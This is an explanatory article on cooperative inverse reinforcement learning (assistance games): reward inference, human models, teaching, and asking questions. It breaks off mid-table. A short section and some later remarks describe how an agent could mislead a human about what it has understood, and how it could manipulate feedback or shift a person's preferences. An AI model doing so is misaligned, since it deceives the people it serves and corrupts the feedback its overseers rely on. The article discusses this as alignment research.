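# Cooperative inverse reward learning: how an agent infers what a human wants, asks about it, and can influence the answer

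## What game do the human and the agent play?

Cooperative inverse reward learning is a way to build AI systems that can help people without a full statement of what they want. A human and an artificial agent work on the same task towards the same goal, but only the human knows the goal. The agent has to infer it during the task from what the human does and how the human answers any questions the agent asks. Researchers usually call the formal version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) or an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

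Engineers usually give an AI system its goal by writing a formula that scores outcomes, and people tend to leave something out of such formulas. In a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed instead that the agent have the same goal in every task, to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The agent starts out uncertain about the reward and gets better at its job as it learns more.

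### Learning a reward by watching

The scoring formula is a reward function, which assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each step of a task. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies the reward function, and the system searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

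Inverse reinforcement learning takes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, assuming that the person chooses well or nearly well. Many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so some algorithms pick one by a rule of thumb, while others keep a probability distribution over all the candidates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two flaws in having an agent watch a human, infer the reward, and then act on it. Both can be seen when the task is making coffee.

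The flaw that is easier to fix is that the agent adopts the human's reward as its own. People's behaviour in the morning shows that they strongly like coffee, and a robot that inferred and adopted this reward would fetch coffee for itself. The fix is to define the agent's goal as getting reward for the human. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, described the intended result as a robot that observes someone's morning routine and makes the coffee the next day while that person is still washing.

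The harder flaw is that a robot learns poorly by only watching. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A person who wanted the robot to learn would stop to explain these things. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup itself and get some guidance. The standard framework leaves no room for this, because the robot can only observe the human doing the task. An earlier model of assistance already had a helper infer a hidden goal, but it treated the human as part of the environment. To represent a human who has reasons to teach, the model needs a second decision-maker, which makes the problem a game.

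### The definition

An assistance game has two players who share a single reward function. The table lists the game's parts, and the right-hand column illustrates them with a cooking task from *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In this task, the human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato).

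| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many units of each ingredient are ready (0, 1 or 2) |
| A_H | The human's possible actions | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or do nothing |
| A_R | The agent's possible actions (R for "robot", the word in the original papers) | The same four options |
| T | Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The counts rise by whatever the two have prepared |
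| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ, which fixes what is good for the human | Sandwich or soup |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The shared reward in state s after actions a_H and a_R | 1 if the meal the human wants is ready, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The prior: the probability of each starting state and each θ | Nothing is ready; both meals are equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count | A value below 1 favours an early meal |

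Before play begins, a random draw from P₀ sets the starting state and θ, which stays the same for the whole episode. Only the human observes θ. Both players know P₀, so the agent knows which goals are possible and how likely each one is at the start.

At each step, both players look at the current state and choose an action. The two actions together produce a reward, which depends on θ, and each player sees what the other did. The transition probabilities then determine the next state.

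Suppose the draw picks soup. In the first step, the human prepares a tomato and the agent prepares meat, which is safe because both recipes need it. If the agent assumes that the human prepares only ingredients she needs, seeing the tomato raises the probability it gives to soup from one half to one. In the second step, the human adds another tomato and the agent adds bread, which completes the soup. If the human had started with bread instead, the inference would have been less obvious, because both recipes use bread.

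Some versions change the order of moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human acts first at each step, and the agent sees that action before choosing its own. The rest of the definition stays the same. This order suits a helper that responds to cues.

A solution is a policy pair, one policy for the human and one for the agent. The best pair maximises the expected value of

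R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the expectation runs over the prior as well as over chance events in the world. The policies therefore have to do well on average across all the goals the human might turn out to have. The formula contains no bonus for learning and none for teaching. An agent that maximises it will still gather information about θ, since a better idea of θ lets it earn more of the shared reward, and the human has a reason to teach for the same cause.

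That also limits what the agent tries to find out. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell compared a system that designs computer chips with one that could act on any part of a person's life. The same definition covers both. The chip-designing system has a reason to learn the person's preferences about chips but little reason to learn about anything else, because its actions affect only chips.

### The agent never sees the reward

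In the original definition, both players receive the reward at every step. This wording can mislead, because the agent's policy can depend only on past states and actions, not on the rewards. Otherwise, the agent in the kitchen could assemble a sandwich, check whether it received a 1, and learn θ without paying attention to the human. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the agent may remain unsure how much reward it has produced even after the episode ends. They contrast this with reward modelling, where human feedback trains a separate model that gives the agent its rewards.

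*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant with many rounds, in which θ can change from one round to the next. The agent never sees θ, but it sees the reward after each round, so it can learn by trial and error which responses to the human's actions tend to bring high reward. In the basic game the agent doesn't see the reward, so it can learn about θ only through the human.

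Questions and answers fit into the same game as actions in A_R and A_H. A designer who wants the agent to be able to ask "Soup or a sandwich?" adds that question to A_R, the possible replies to A_H, and a record of which question is unanswered to the state. Like any other human action, the reply is evidence about θ, and its strength depends on how likely the human would have been to give it under each θ. Asking also takes up a step in which the agent could have chopped something, and with γ = 0.9, a meal that arrives one step later is worth 0.9 times as much.

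### One decision-maker in place of two

Games in which the players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has to consider what the other may have seen and what the other may believe in turn, and the computing time for general methods grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier to solve than this general case, because the human's knowledge of θ is the only private information in the game.

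The proof turns the game into a problem for a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see, which excludes θ. At each step the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the human a short rule, such as "if you want soup, prepare a tomato; if you want a sandwich, prepare bread". The human follows the part of the rule that matches what she wants. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a strategy that earns the same reward. The players don't need a real coordinator, since each has enough information to work out the instructions.

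The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who acts step by step while part of the situation stays hidden. Each situation combines a world state with a value of the reward parameter θ, so |S| world states and |Θ| possible reward parameters give |S| × |Θ| possible situations. The kitchen has 27 possible ingredient counts and two possible meals, so it has 54 possible situations.

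The reduction leaves the coordinator with many instructions to choose from, because a rule for the human must name an action for every possible θ. With four actions and two meals there are 4² = 16 such rules, and each can go with any of the agent's four actions, for 64 combinations. With ten meals there would be more than four million combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this growth by using the fact that the human is fully informed. A human who knows θ can calculate her own best action for any plan the agent might follow, so the algorithm can fill in her part and search over the agent's actions alone.

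On a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, Hadfield-Menell reports that the standard exact method took about 395 seconds and the improved one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the improved one solved the task with six recipes in about a third of a second. These tasks are small, however, and POMDPs are themselves hard to solve. Lazarski and Fisac still consider exact planning of this kind too slow to run during a live interaction, except in special classes of game such as the one they identify.

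The reduction also shows what the agent needs to remember. Its belief is the probability it gives to each possible value of θ, and there is always an optimal policy pair in which the agent's choice depends only on the current state and this belief. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that still matters for the decision. Suppose one unit of bread and one of meat are ready, and the agent gives soup a probability of 0.7. Its best next move doesn't depend on who prepared the bread or how the probability reached 0.7. Without this result, a policy might need a separate entry for every possible history, and there are over a million sequences of actions after only five steps in the kitchen.

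In the optimal pair of policies, the human's policy depends on the current state, the agent's belief about θ, and θ itself. She considers the agent's belief because it affects what the agent will do next. She can calculate this belief because she knows the prior and has seen every action.

All of this describes the best that two perfectly coordinated players could achieve, as if they had agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that practice falls short of this, because nobody can program the human to follow her half of the agreed policies. With a real person, the agent has to rely on a human model, which is an assumption about how likely each action or answer is for each θ. The accuracy of the agent's belief about θ depends on that assumption.

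### Names, and a neighbouring idea

"Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL) is the older name, and recent papers tend to use "assistance game". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a two-player game between an assistant and a user in which the assistant cannot observe the goal they share. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the two names as equivalent. Hadfield-Menell distinguishes them on AXRP, describing CIRL as the simplest kind of assistance game, with one human and one fixed θ that the human knows from the start. Other assistance games may have several people, or preferences that change over time.

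Despite its similar name, inverse reward design is a separate idea. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward function that a designer has already written and treats it as evidence about the reward the designer intended. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and tests it on terrain that has only these features. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered, and if it takes her reward function literally, it may drive in. With inverse reward design, the robot instead infers which intended rewards would have led a competent designer to write this reward function for the test terrain. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if the resulting behaviour would earn more of the intended reward during testing. Because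 the test terrain had no lava, an intended reward that heavily penalises lava explains Alice's reward function as well as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore be unsure about lava, and if it also plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, it will drive around it.

The uncertainty is not enough without that cautious planning, because a robot that averaged over the plausible rewards might still cross the lava. But a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected progress to come from asking the designer follow-up questions. Inverse reward design is a short special case of the assistance game in which the human's only move is to write down a reward function and the agent does the rest. It differs from inverse reinforcement learning in that the agent's evidence is a written formula rather than observed behaviour.

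### What the human can hold beliefs about

So far "belief" has meant the agent's belief about θ. The human has beliefs too, and what they are about matters for any question of influence. She may have beliefs about θ, or what she wants from the task. She also has beliefs about the world, such as whether any tomatoes are left, and about what the agent has understood, such as whether it has realised that she is making soup.

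In the basic game, nothing the agent does or says can alter the human's view of θ, because she observes it at the start and it never changes. Her beliefs about the world and about the agent's understanding do change during play, and the agent can influence them. If it reports that the tomatoes have run out, she may settle for showing it something else. If it asks "How many tomatoes shall I chop?", she will probably conclude that it has already worked out she wants soup, whether or not it has.

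Under a strict reading of the formal definition, she cannot be wrong on either point. She sees the full state of the world and can calculate the agent's belief, so the question about tomatoes would tell her nothing new. Real people see only part of the world and cannot calculate the agent's belief. They have to judge what the agent has understood from its behaviour and wording, both of which can mislead them.

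The model at least includes this influence, so an analyst can study it. *AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey of the field, observes that most methods for learning from feedback assume that the people who give it are outside the environment in which the system acts. Manipulation becomes possible when that assumption fails and the system's actions affect those people. The survey contrasts these methods with CIRL, which places the human inside the environment as a second player whose actions can depend on what the agent does.

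The assumption that the human knows θ is questionable. Hadfield-Menell conceded on AXRP that it can look "fishy", especially if θ represents everything a person would want on reflection and not just what she wants for lunch today. If the human doesn't know θ, her beliefs about her own goal are also open to influence.

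## How does the agent work out the reward from what the human does?

The agent uses Bayes' rule. It starts from the prior over the reward parameter θ. Each time the human acts, it raises the probability of the values of θ under which that action was likely and lowers the probability of the others:

new belief in θ ∝ P(action | state, θ) × old belief in θ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent still has to rescale the results so that they sum to one. The term P(action | state, θ) is the human model, and the agent learns only through it. If the human would have acted the same way under every θ, the agent learns nothing from her action.

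### The usual human model

Most work on assistance games assumes that people tend to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, and that worse mistakes are rarer. The Boltzmann model expresses this with an exponential:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the human can expect if she takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. When the rationality parameter β is 0, she chooses at random, and when β is large, she almost always takes the best action. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, she picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and more than 99% at β = 5.

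In the cooking task, suppose for simplicity that the human can prepare only bread or tomato, and that a useful ingredient is worth 1 and a useless one 0. Soup needs both, so a human who wants soup picks bread half the time, whatever β is. A sandwich needs bread but no tomato, so with β = 2 a human who wants a sandwich picks bread 88% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds and sees the human pick bread, the probability it assigns to a sandwich rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or about 64%. If it sees her pick tomato instead, the probability it assigns to soup rises to about 81%. With a perfectly rational human these figures become 67% and 100%, so bread still leaves the agent uncertain, because a human who wants soup also picks it half the time.

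*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from the requirement that how much likelier one action is than another should depend only on the gap between their values, not on what other actions are available. With three actions, the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. The gaps add while the odds multiply, and exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products. With only two actions, the requirement is met automatically, so it doesn't single out the Boltzmann form for the pairwise comparisons that developers commonly use to train language models. The paper also presents the requirement as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question.

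The same requirement causes trouble when some actions are near-duplicates. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann model treats them as eleven separate options and gives the paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability. An agent that uses this model of the human could badly misjudge how much an action reveals about the reward because of how its designer listed the options. Lazarski and Fisac avoid the problem in their block-building task by treating placements that differ only in position or direction as one action.

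The agent also cannot separate β from the size of the rewards by observing choices, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore look the same as a careless person with strong ones. Designers usually choose a value for β in advance. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods for learning a reward from human feedback treat β as one fixed number that stands for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

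### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

The simplest version of this human model describes an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that a human who wants the best result should sometimes act differently.

A human and an agent make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and makes two items, in any combination. The agent watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Since the agent can't learn any more before it acts, its best policy is to act as if θ were the average of its belief about θ.

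Suppose the human acts as if she were alone. Two paperclips earn her 2θ, two staples earn 2(1 − θ), and one of each earns 1. She therefore makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if θ is exactly ½. The preferred item is worth ¾ on average, so her two items earn an average of 1.5. When the agent sees two paperclips, it infers that θ is between ½ and 1, with an average of ¾. It then makes 90 paperclips, which earn 67.5 on average, because 50 of each would earn only 50. The same reasoning applies when she makes two staples, so the expected total is 1.5 + 67.5 = 69.

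Now suppose she takes the agent's response into account. If she makes one of each, the agent concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. If she makes two paperclips, the agent makes 90 more, for a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ. One of each is therefore better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Similarly, one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of her own output by 0.02, but raises the value of the agent's output from 45.9 (90 staples) to 50.

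At θ = ½, making one of each brings in 5 more than the alternative. This advantage shrinks linearly to zero at both ends, so it averages 2.5 within the range. θ falls in the range with probability 10/92, so the expected gain is 2.5 × 10/92 = 25/92, or about 0.27, and the total rises to about 69.27.

That is an improvement of less than half a percent, but little more was possible. Even an agent that knew θ exactly would earn only about 67.78 from its own items, 0.28 more than the 67.5 it earns after watching an expert, and teaching captures nearly all of that difference. The example proves that expert behaviour is not always best in front of a learner, but it doesn't show how much teaching helps in other tasks. It also shows that the human can gain by teaching an agent that doesn't expect to be taught. The agent here can still assume that she is an expert. When it sees one of each, it will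 conclude that θ is exactly ½, which is usually a little off, but it will still make the right supplies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration on a larger task, with simulated humans. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the episode while the agent watches. The agent then starts from a random square and takes over. The reward of a square depends on how close it is to certain known points, and θ says how good or bad each point is. The agent infers θ by looking for a reward that would produce visits like the ones it saw. The teaching human therefore picks the path τ that maximises

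φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

In this formula, φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each point, and φ_θ is the record the agent would expect on average if θ were the true reward. The first term is the reward she earns along the path. The second, weighted by η, penalizes her for giving a misleading impression.

The experiment used 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 points on the grid. The teaching path led to better results than the expert path on every measure, including how much reward the agent lost by not knowing θ. One illustration shows why. The expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the agent learns little beyond where that area is. The teacher visits both good areas, so the agent infers the reward across the whole map much more accurately.

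A follow-up varied how rational the agent assumed the human to be. A middle setting worked best, because assuming some imperfection gives the human room to communicate her reward. If the agent expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from watching her. If it expects perfect behaviour, she cannot show which reward is hers, because many different rewards lead to the same perfect path.

### Do people teach?

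*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026, first presented in 2016) tested whether real people teach, as simulated humans are programmed to. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were just doing the task and earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others were showing, and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but the people who were showing still preferred routes that ruled out the other goals early. For two of the goals, the researchers had identified such a route in advance. People who were showing took it on an average of 1.82 out of 3 attempts, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

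A second experiment, with 58 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or deducted points. People who were showing the task walked over several safe colours even when a plain white path was available, and some went back and forth between safe tiles. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. They did not win fewer points by doing this. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes the paths come from an expert. It recovered the true reward better from the paths of people who were showing the task.

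These participants had explicit instructions to teach, and their bonus depended on it. The experiments show that people can teach through their actions and that a simple learner benefits, but not how often people teach unprompted while working with a machine. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study of people collaborating with a robot and found signs of teaching, but they call the study very preliminary.

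### Agents that expect to be taught

If people teach, an agent can benefit without knowing it, but it can learn more by interpreting their actions as teaching. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to inform the agent, and a pragmatic agent takes this into account when interpreting them. Listeners do something similar in conversation. If someone says "some of the guests have left", most people conclude that others are still there, because a helpful speaker would have said "all" if everyone had left.

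Malik and colleagues computed the best policy pair for a version of the soup-or-sandwich task. The agent starts by preparing meat. The human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup, since only soup needs them, and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if she were alone, but every sandwich ingredient could also go into soup, so preparing one wouldn't show the agent which meal she wants. The agent knows she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup, so it infers from her inaction that she wants a sandwich.

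*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combined this kind of reasoning with the Boltzmann model. In the paper's model, the human is more likely to choose actions that lead to good results for the team, including their effect on the agent's belief. The agent uses her choice rule as the likelihood in its Bayesian update. Her choice rule and the agent's update rule depend on each other, so the algorithm has to find a mutually consistent pair, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

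In one simulated kitchen, the human wants soup, but the agent begins with a strong belief that she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A pragmatic agent reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it changes its belief. An agent that assumes she is an expert acting alone sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants. The table gives the chance of cooking the right meal in a larger version with four recipes, depending on how rational the simulated human is.

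| Human's rationality | Solitary expert, with an agent that assumes one | Pedagogic human, pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is small when the human's choices are very noisy, because her mistakes obscure subtle signals. In the other rows it is large, and far larger than in the paperclips example. These figures assume that the agent has the right model of the human. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) showed that interpreting her choices literally is more robust when the agent doesn't know whether she is teaching.

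The human and the agent also need to agree on what the human's actions mean. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours is the obvious convention, but the reverse works just as well if both parties expect it. People tend to converge on whichever convention stands out, and an agent that computes its half of the policy pair alone has to find the same one.

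### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac give both parties a common starting point and limit how far the reasoning goes. Their agent models three simpler players, one after another, and bases its own policy on the last.

| Level | Player | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Solitary expert | Works towards the goal as if alone |
| R1 | Literal agent | Assumes the human is H0, updates its belief and helps accordingly |
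| H2 | Pedagogic human | Predicts how R1 will respond to each action and chooses with that in mind |
| R3 | Pragmatic agent | Assumes the human is H2, updates its belief and helps accordingly |

R1 is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. To see where it goes wrong, take a task in which the human and the agent build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human adds a block, and then the agent adds the last one.

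Suppose the human wants the wide shape and the agent gives it a prior probability of b. She puts a block at the side. A solitary expert who wanted the wide shape would always do this. One who wanted the tall shape needs a block in each place and doesn't mind which comes first, so she would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives

belief in the wide shape = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. The formula assumes a perfectly rational expert, and a noisier one would provide weaker evidence. If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to one third. It passes one half only if b is above one third, because 4b must be greater than 1 + b.

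Below that point, the human can't get the shape she wants. If she puts her block at the side, the agent still thinks the tall shape is more likely and completes it by putting the last block on top. If she puts her block on top, the agent becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. An agent that starts with a belief above two thirds in the wrong shape will build that shape whatever she does, even though she knows what she wants and makes no mistakes.

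The pragmatic agent escapes because H2 has a reason to prefer one action where H0 had none. Suppose each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block costs 1, and that R1 is itself slightly noisy, with a rationality parameter of 1. With b = 0.2, R1 follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time. After a top block it is sure of the tall shape, so it wrongly adds a second top block only 12% of the time. These are the expected rewards for H2:

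| What the human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape now does better to place a block on top, because that makes her goal clearer to R1. A side block is therefore the best choice only for someone who wants the wide shape. R3 takes this into account, so if the human is fully rational, it becomes certain after one side block that she wants the wide shape, however low its prior for that shape was.

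The argument depends on the noise in R1. If R1 always took its best action, it would build the tall shape after either block, and H2 would again have no reason to prefer either one. The closer R1 comes to this, the smaller the differences in the table become. A perfectly rational human will still act on them, but a real person may not notice them.

### When one round is enough

Each level in this chain responds to the one before it. In principle the chain could go on for ever, with an H4 who anticipates R3, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac proved that it can stop at R3, with an optimal policy pair for the whole of the remaining task, if two conditions hold:

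- **Every goal has its own signal.** For each possible θ, the actions that are best for H2 must not be best for her under any other θ.
- **The signal costs nothing.** After sending it, the human and the agent must still be able to do as well as if the agent had known θ all along.

Under the first condition, R3 can infer θ exactly from a fully rational human's action. Under the second, the pair can then earn as much reward as if both parties had known θ from the start. No policies can do better than that, so these are optimal and neither party can improve on the result by changing its policy. The time needed to check the conditions and compute the policies grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each party, which makes the method fast enough for live use.

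The block task meets both conditions. The paperclips example meets neither. It has infinitely many values of θ but only three human actions, and making one of each slightly reduces the human's reward. Any task with more goals than available actions fails in the same way. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work cases where one action is best for several goals, so that it narrows down the goal without identifying it. They tested the method on the block task in simulation, without human participants.

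### Computing a policy pair

In tasks that do not meet these conditions, the agent has to plan over several steps. The method of Malik and colleagues from 2018 works backwards from the end of the task. The algorithm considers possible plans for the agent, each of which specifies an action now and a further plan for every action the human might take in response. For each plan σ it computes a value for every situation s, which combines the state of the world with a value of θ:

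value of σ in s = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of the expected value of the plan that follows a_H

Equations like this, which express the value of a situation in terms of the value of the next one, are called Bellman equations. Taking the maximum over the human's actions determines what she does, so the algorithm doesn't have to search through every rule she might follow.

The same step lets the designer drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The algorithm averages over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one, instead of taking the maximum. The Boltzmann model is one way to set these probabilities. She still considers what the agent will do next when she chooses, so she is still teaching it, but she can make mistakes.

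With three ingredients, the standard exact method did not finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also built the idea into approximate planners, which sample possible futures instead of working through all of them. One of the cooking tasks they solved had about ten billion states. They acknowledged that this was still far from the continuous, high-dimensional problems of the real world.

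### Learning a policy pair by playing

To plan, the agent must know the rules of the game and how the human chooses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied the many-round variant of the game, where θ can change between rounds. They asked what two parties can achieve if they start without a common code and have to develop one as they play.

Success is measured by regret, the gap between the two parties' total reward and a benchmark. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed policy pair, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Over T rounds, the algorithms keep regret to roughly T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic terms and factors that depend on the number of actions. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the two parties earn on average at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. If the two parties agree beforehand on a code that lets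 the human announce a new policy for the agent, regret falls to roughly √T. For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100.

The human's algorithm uses the past values of θ to compute a good pair of policies, one for her and one for the agent. She follows hers and rarely changes it, which gives the agent time to learn how to respond. For each human action, the agent keeps a separate record of which responses have earned high reward.

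The figure of 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing a code. If the human has only ten signals, the agent can use at most ten different responses, and the two must choose the ten responses that together satisfy the most preferences. This is called the maximum coverage problem. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best solution, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

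The guarantee concerns the long run, which may mean a very large number of rounds. With ten actions for each party, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is about 100. If the constants omitted from the formula are close to one, the bound becomes informative only after about 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary, so actual learning could be much faster.

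The result also requires that the sets of preferences and actions be finite and that each party take one action per round. The agent must see the reward after every round, which it cannot do in the basic assistance game. Both the human and the agent must run suitable algorithms.

The guarantee also assumes that, although the preferences may change from round to round, the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so nothing that happens in the game can affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails without this condition. Their proof uses a guessing game in which the human has one fewer signal than there are preferences, and an adversary picks each new preference after studying the play so far. With five preferences and four signals, the adversary can hold the two parties to an average success rate of 50%, however long they play, while the best fixed pair would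 have succeeded at least 80% of the time. This adversary is the worst case, and a person whose wishes shift during a conversation need not behave like one. But the guarantee no longer applies if the agent's actions can change what the person wants.

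## What changes when the agent can ask during the task?

The agents described so far learned mostly by watching. An agent that can ask questions also has some control over what it learns and when. How much it gains from this depends on whether the designer has it learn the reward first and then optimise it, or uses a single policy that learns and acts within the same episode, as in assistance games.

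### Learning the reward, then optimising it

In reward modelling, people give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to earn high scores from the model. The feedback can consist of demonstrations, ratings or choices between alternatives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, usually relies on choices. A person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices well:

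P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly on the reward model, which is used in place of the person at this stage.

Everitt and colleagues drew reward modelling and assistance games as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what a decision-maker knows when it chooses. Analysts use such diagrams to work out when an agent would gain by influencing human feedback. In the reward modelling diagram, the human's preferences affect the feedback, which affects the rewards at later steps. The agent's past behaviour also affects the feedback, because people are judging what the agent has done. In the assistance game diagram, the human's preferences affect the rewards directly, and a human action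 replaces the feedback.

| | Reward modelling | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What the human contributes at each step | Feedback on what the agent has done | An action in the task |
| What this contribution affects | The agent's later rewards | The next state of the world and the agent's knowledge |
| How the human's preferences affect the reward | Only through the feedback | Directly |
| Whether the agent sees the reward | Yes | No |

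The difference matters when the human makes a mistake. In reward modelling, mistaken feedback changes the reward the agent optimises, so the agent has no reason to look for the error. In an assistance game, a mistaken action or answer misleads the agent about θ, but its goal is still what the human really wants, so it has a reason to look for more evidence as long as it is uncertain about θ.

Reward modelling can continue during the task, as in the version that Everitt and colleagues describe, where the agent keeps receiving feedback while it acts. Rohin Shah, first author on *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), described reward modelling on the podcast TalkRL as a system with two modules, one that works out what people want and one that acts on the result. Assistance differs in that a single module does both.

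Shah was describing what a system does when it runs, not how its developers train it. Developers can use human feedback to train a system that acts like an assistant, asking questions and drawing inferences as it works, or one that keeps learning what the human wants separate from acting on it.

### Reward learning as a special case

Shah and colleagues found that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions. The game must be communicative, meaning the human's actions carry information but don't change the world. It must also have two phases, with all communication finished before the agent starts to act on the world.

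The reason is that, under these restrictions, the agent can change only its own belief during the communication phase. During the action phase it learns nothing more, so its belief b stays fixed. A policy π is then worth

Σ b(θ) × (expected reward from π if the reward parameter is θ)

where the sum runs over all values of θ. The agent picks the policy with the highest total. A reward learner does the same thing when its first module passes a probability distribution over rewards to its second.

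An ideal agent therefore does at least as well without the restrictions, because it can still ask everything first and then act if that is the best plan. This holds only if the restricted and unrestricted agents have the same prior, human model and available questions. If the human is available at the start and can tell the agent everything about θ with no penalty for asking, removing the restrictions gains nothing. Shah used household examples, mostly from the kitchen, to illustrate the cases where removing them does help.

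### Making the crust before asking about the filling

A robot has to bake a pie for Alice. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but she is at the office and the robot can't reach her. The crust is the same for all three, so a good plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and add it. According to Shah on TalkRL, a reward learner can't express this plan, because the question comes in the middle of the work and the last step depends on an answer the robot doesn't have yet.

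Invented numbers can illustrate the benefit. Suppose the crust takes three steps, filling and baking take two, and asking a question and getting the answer takes one. Alice gets home after four steps. The right pie earns a reward of 1 when it is ready, the wrong pie earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance of the right pie | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
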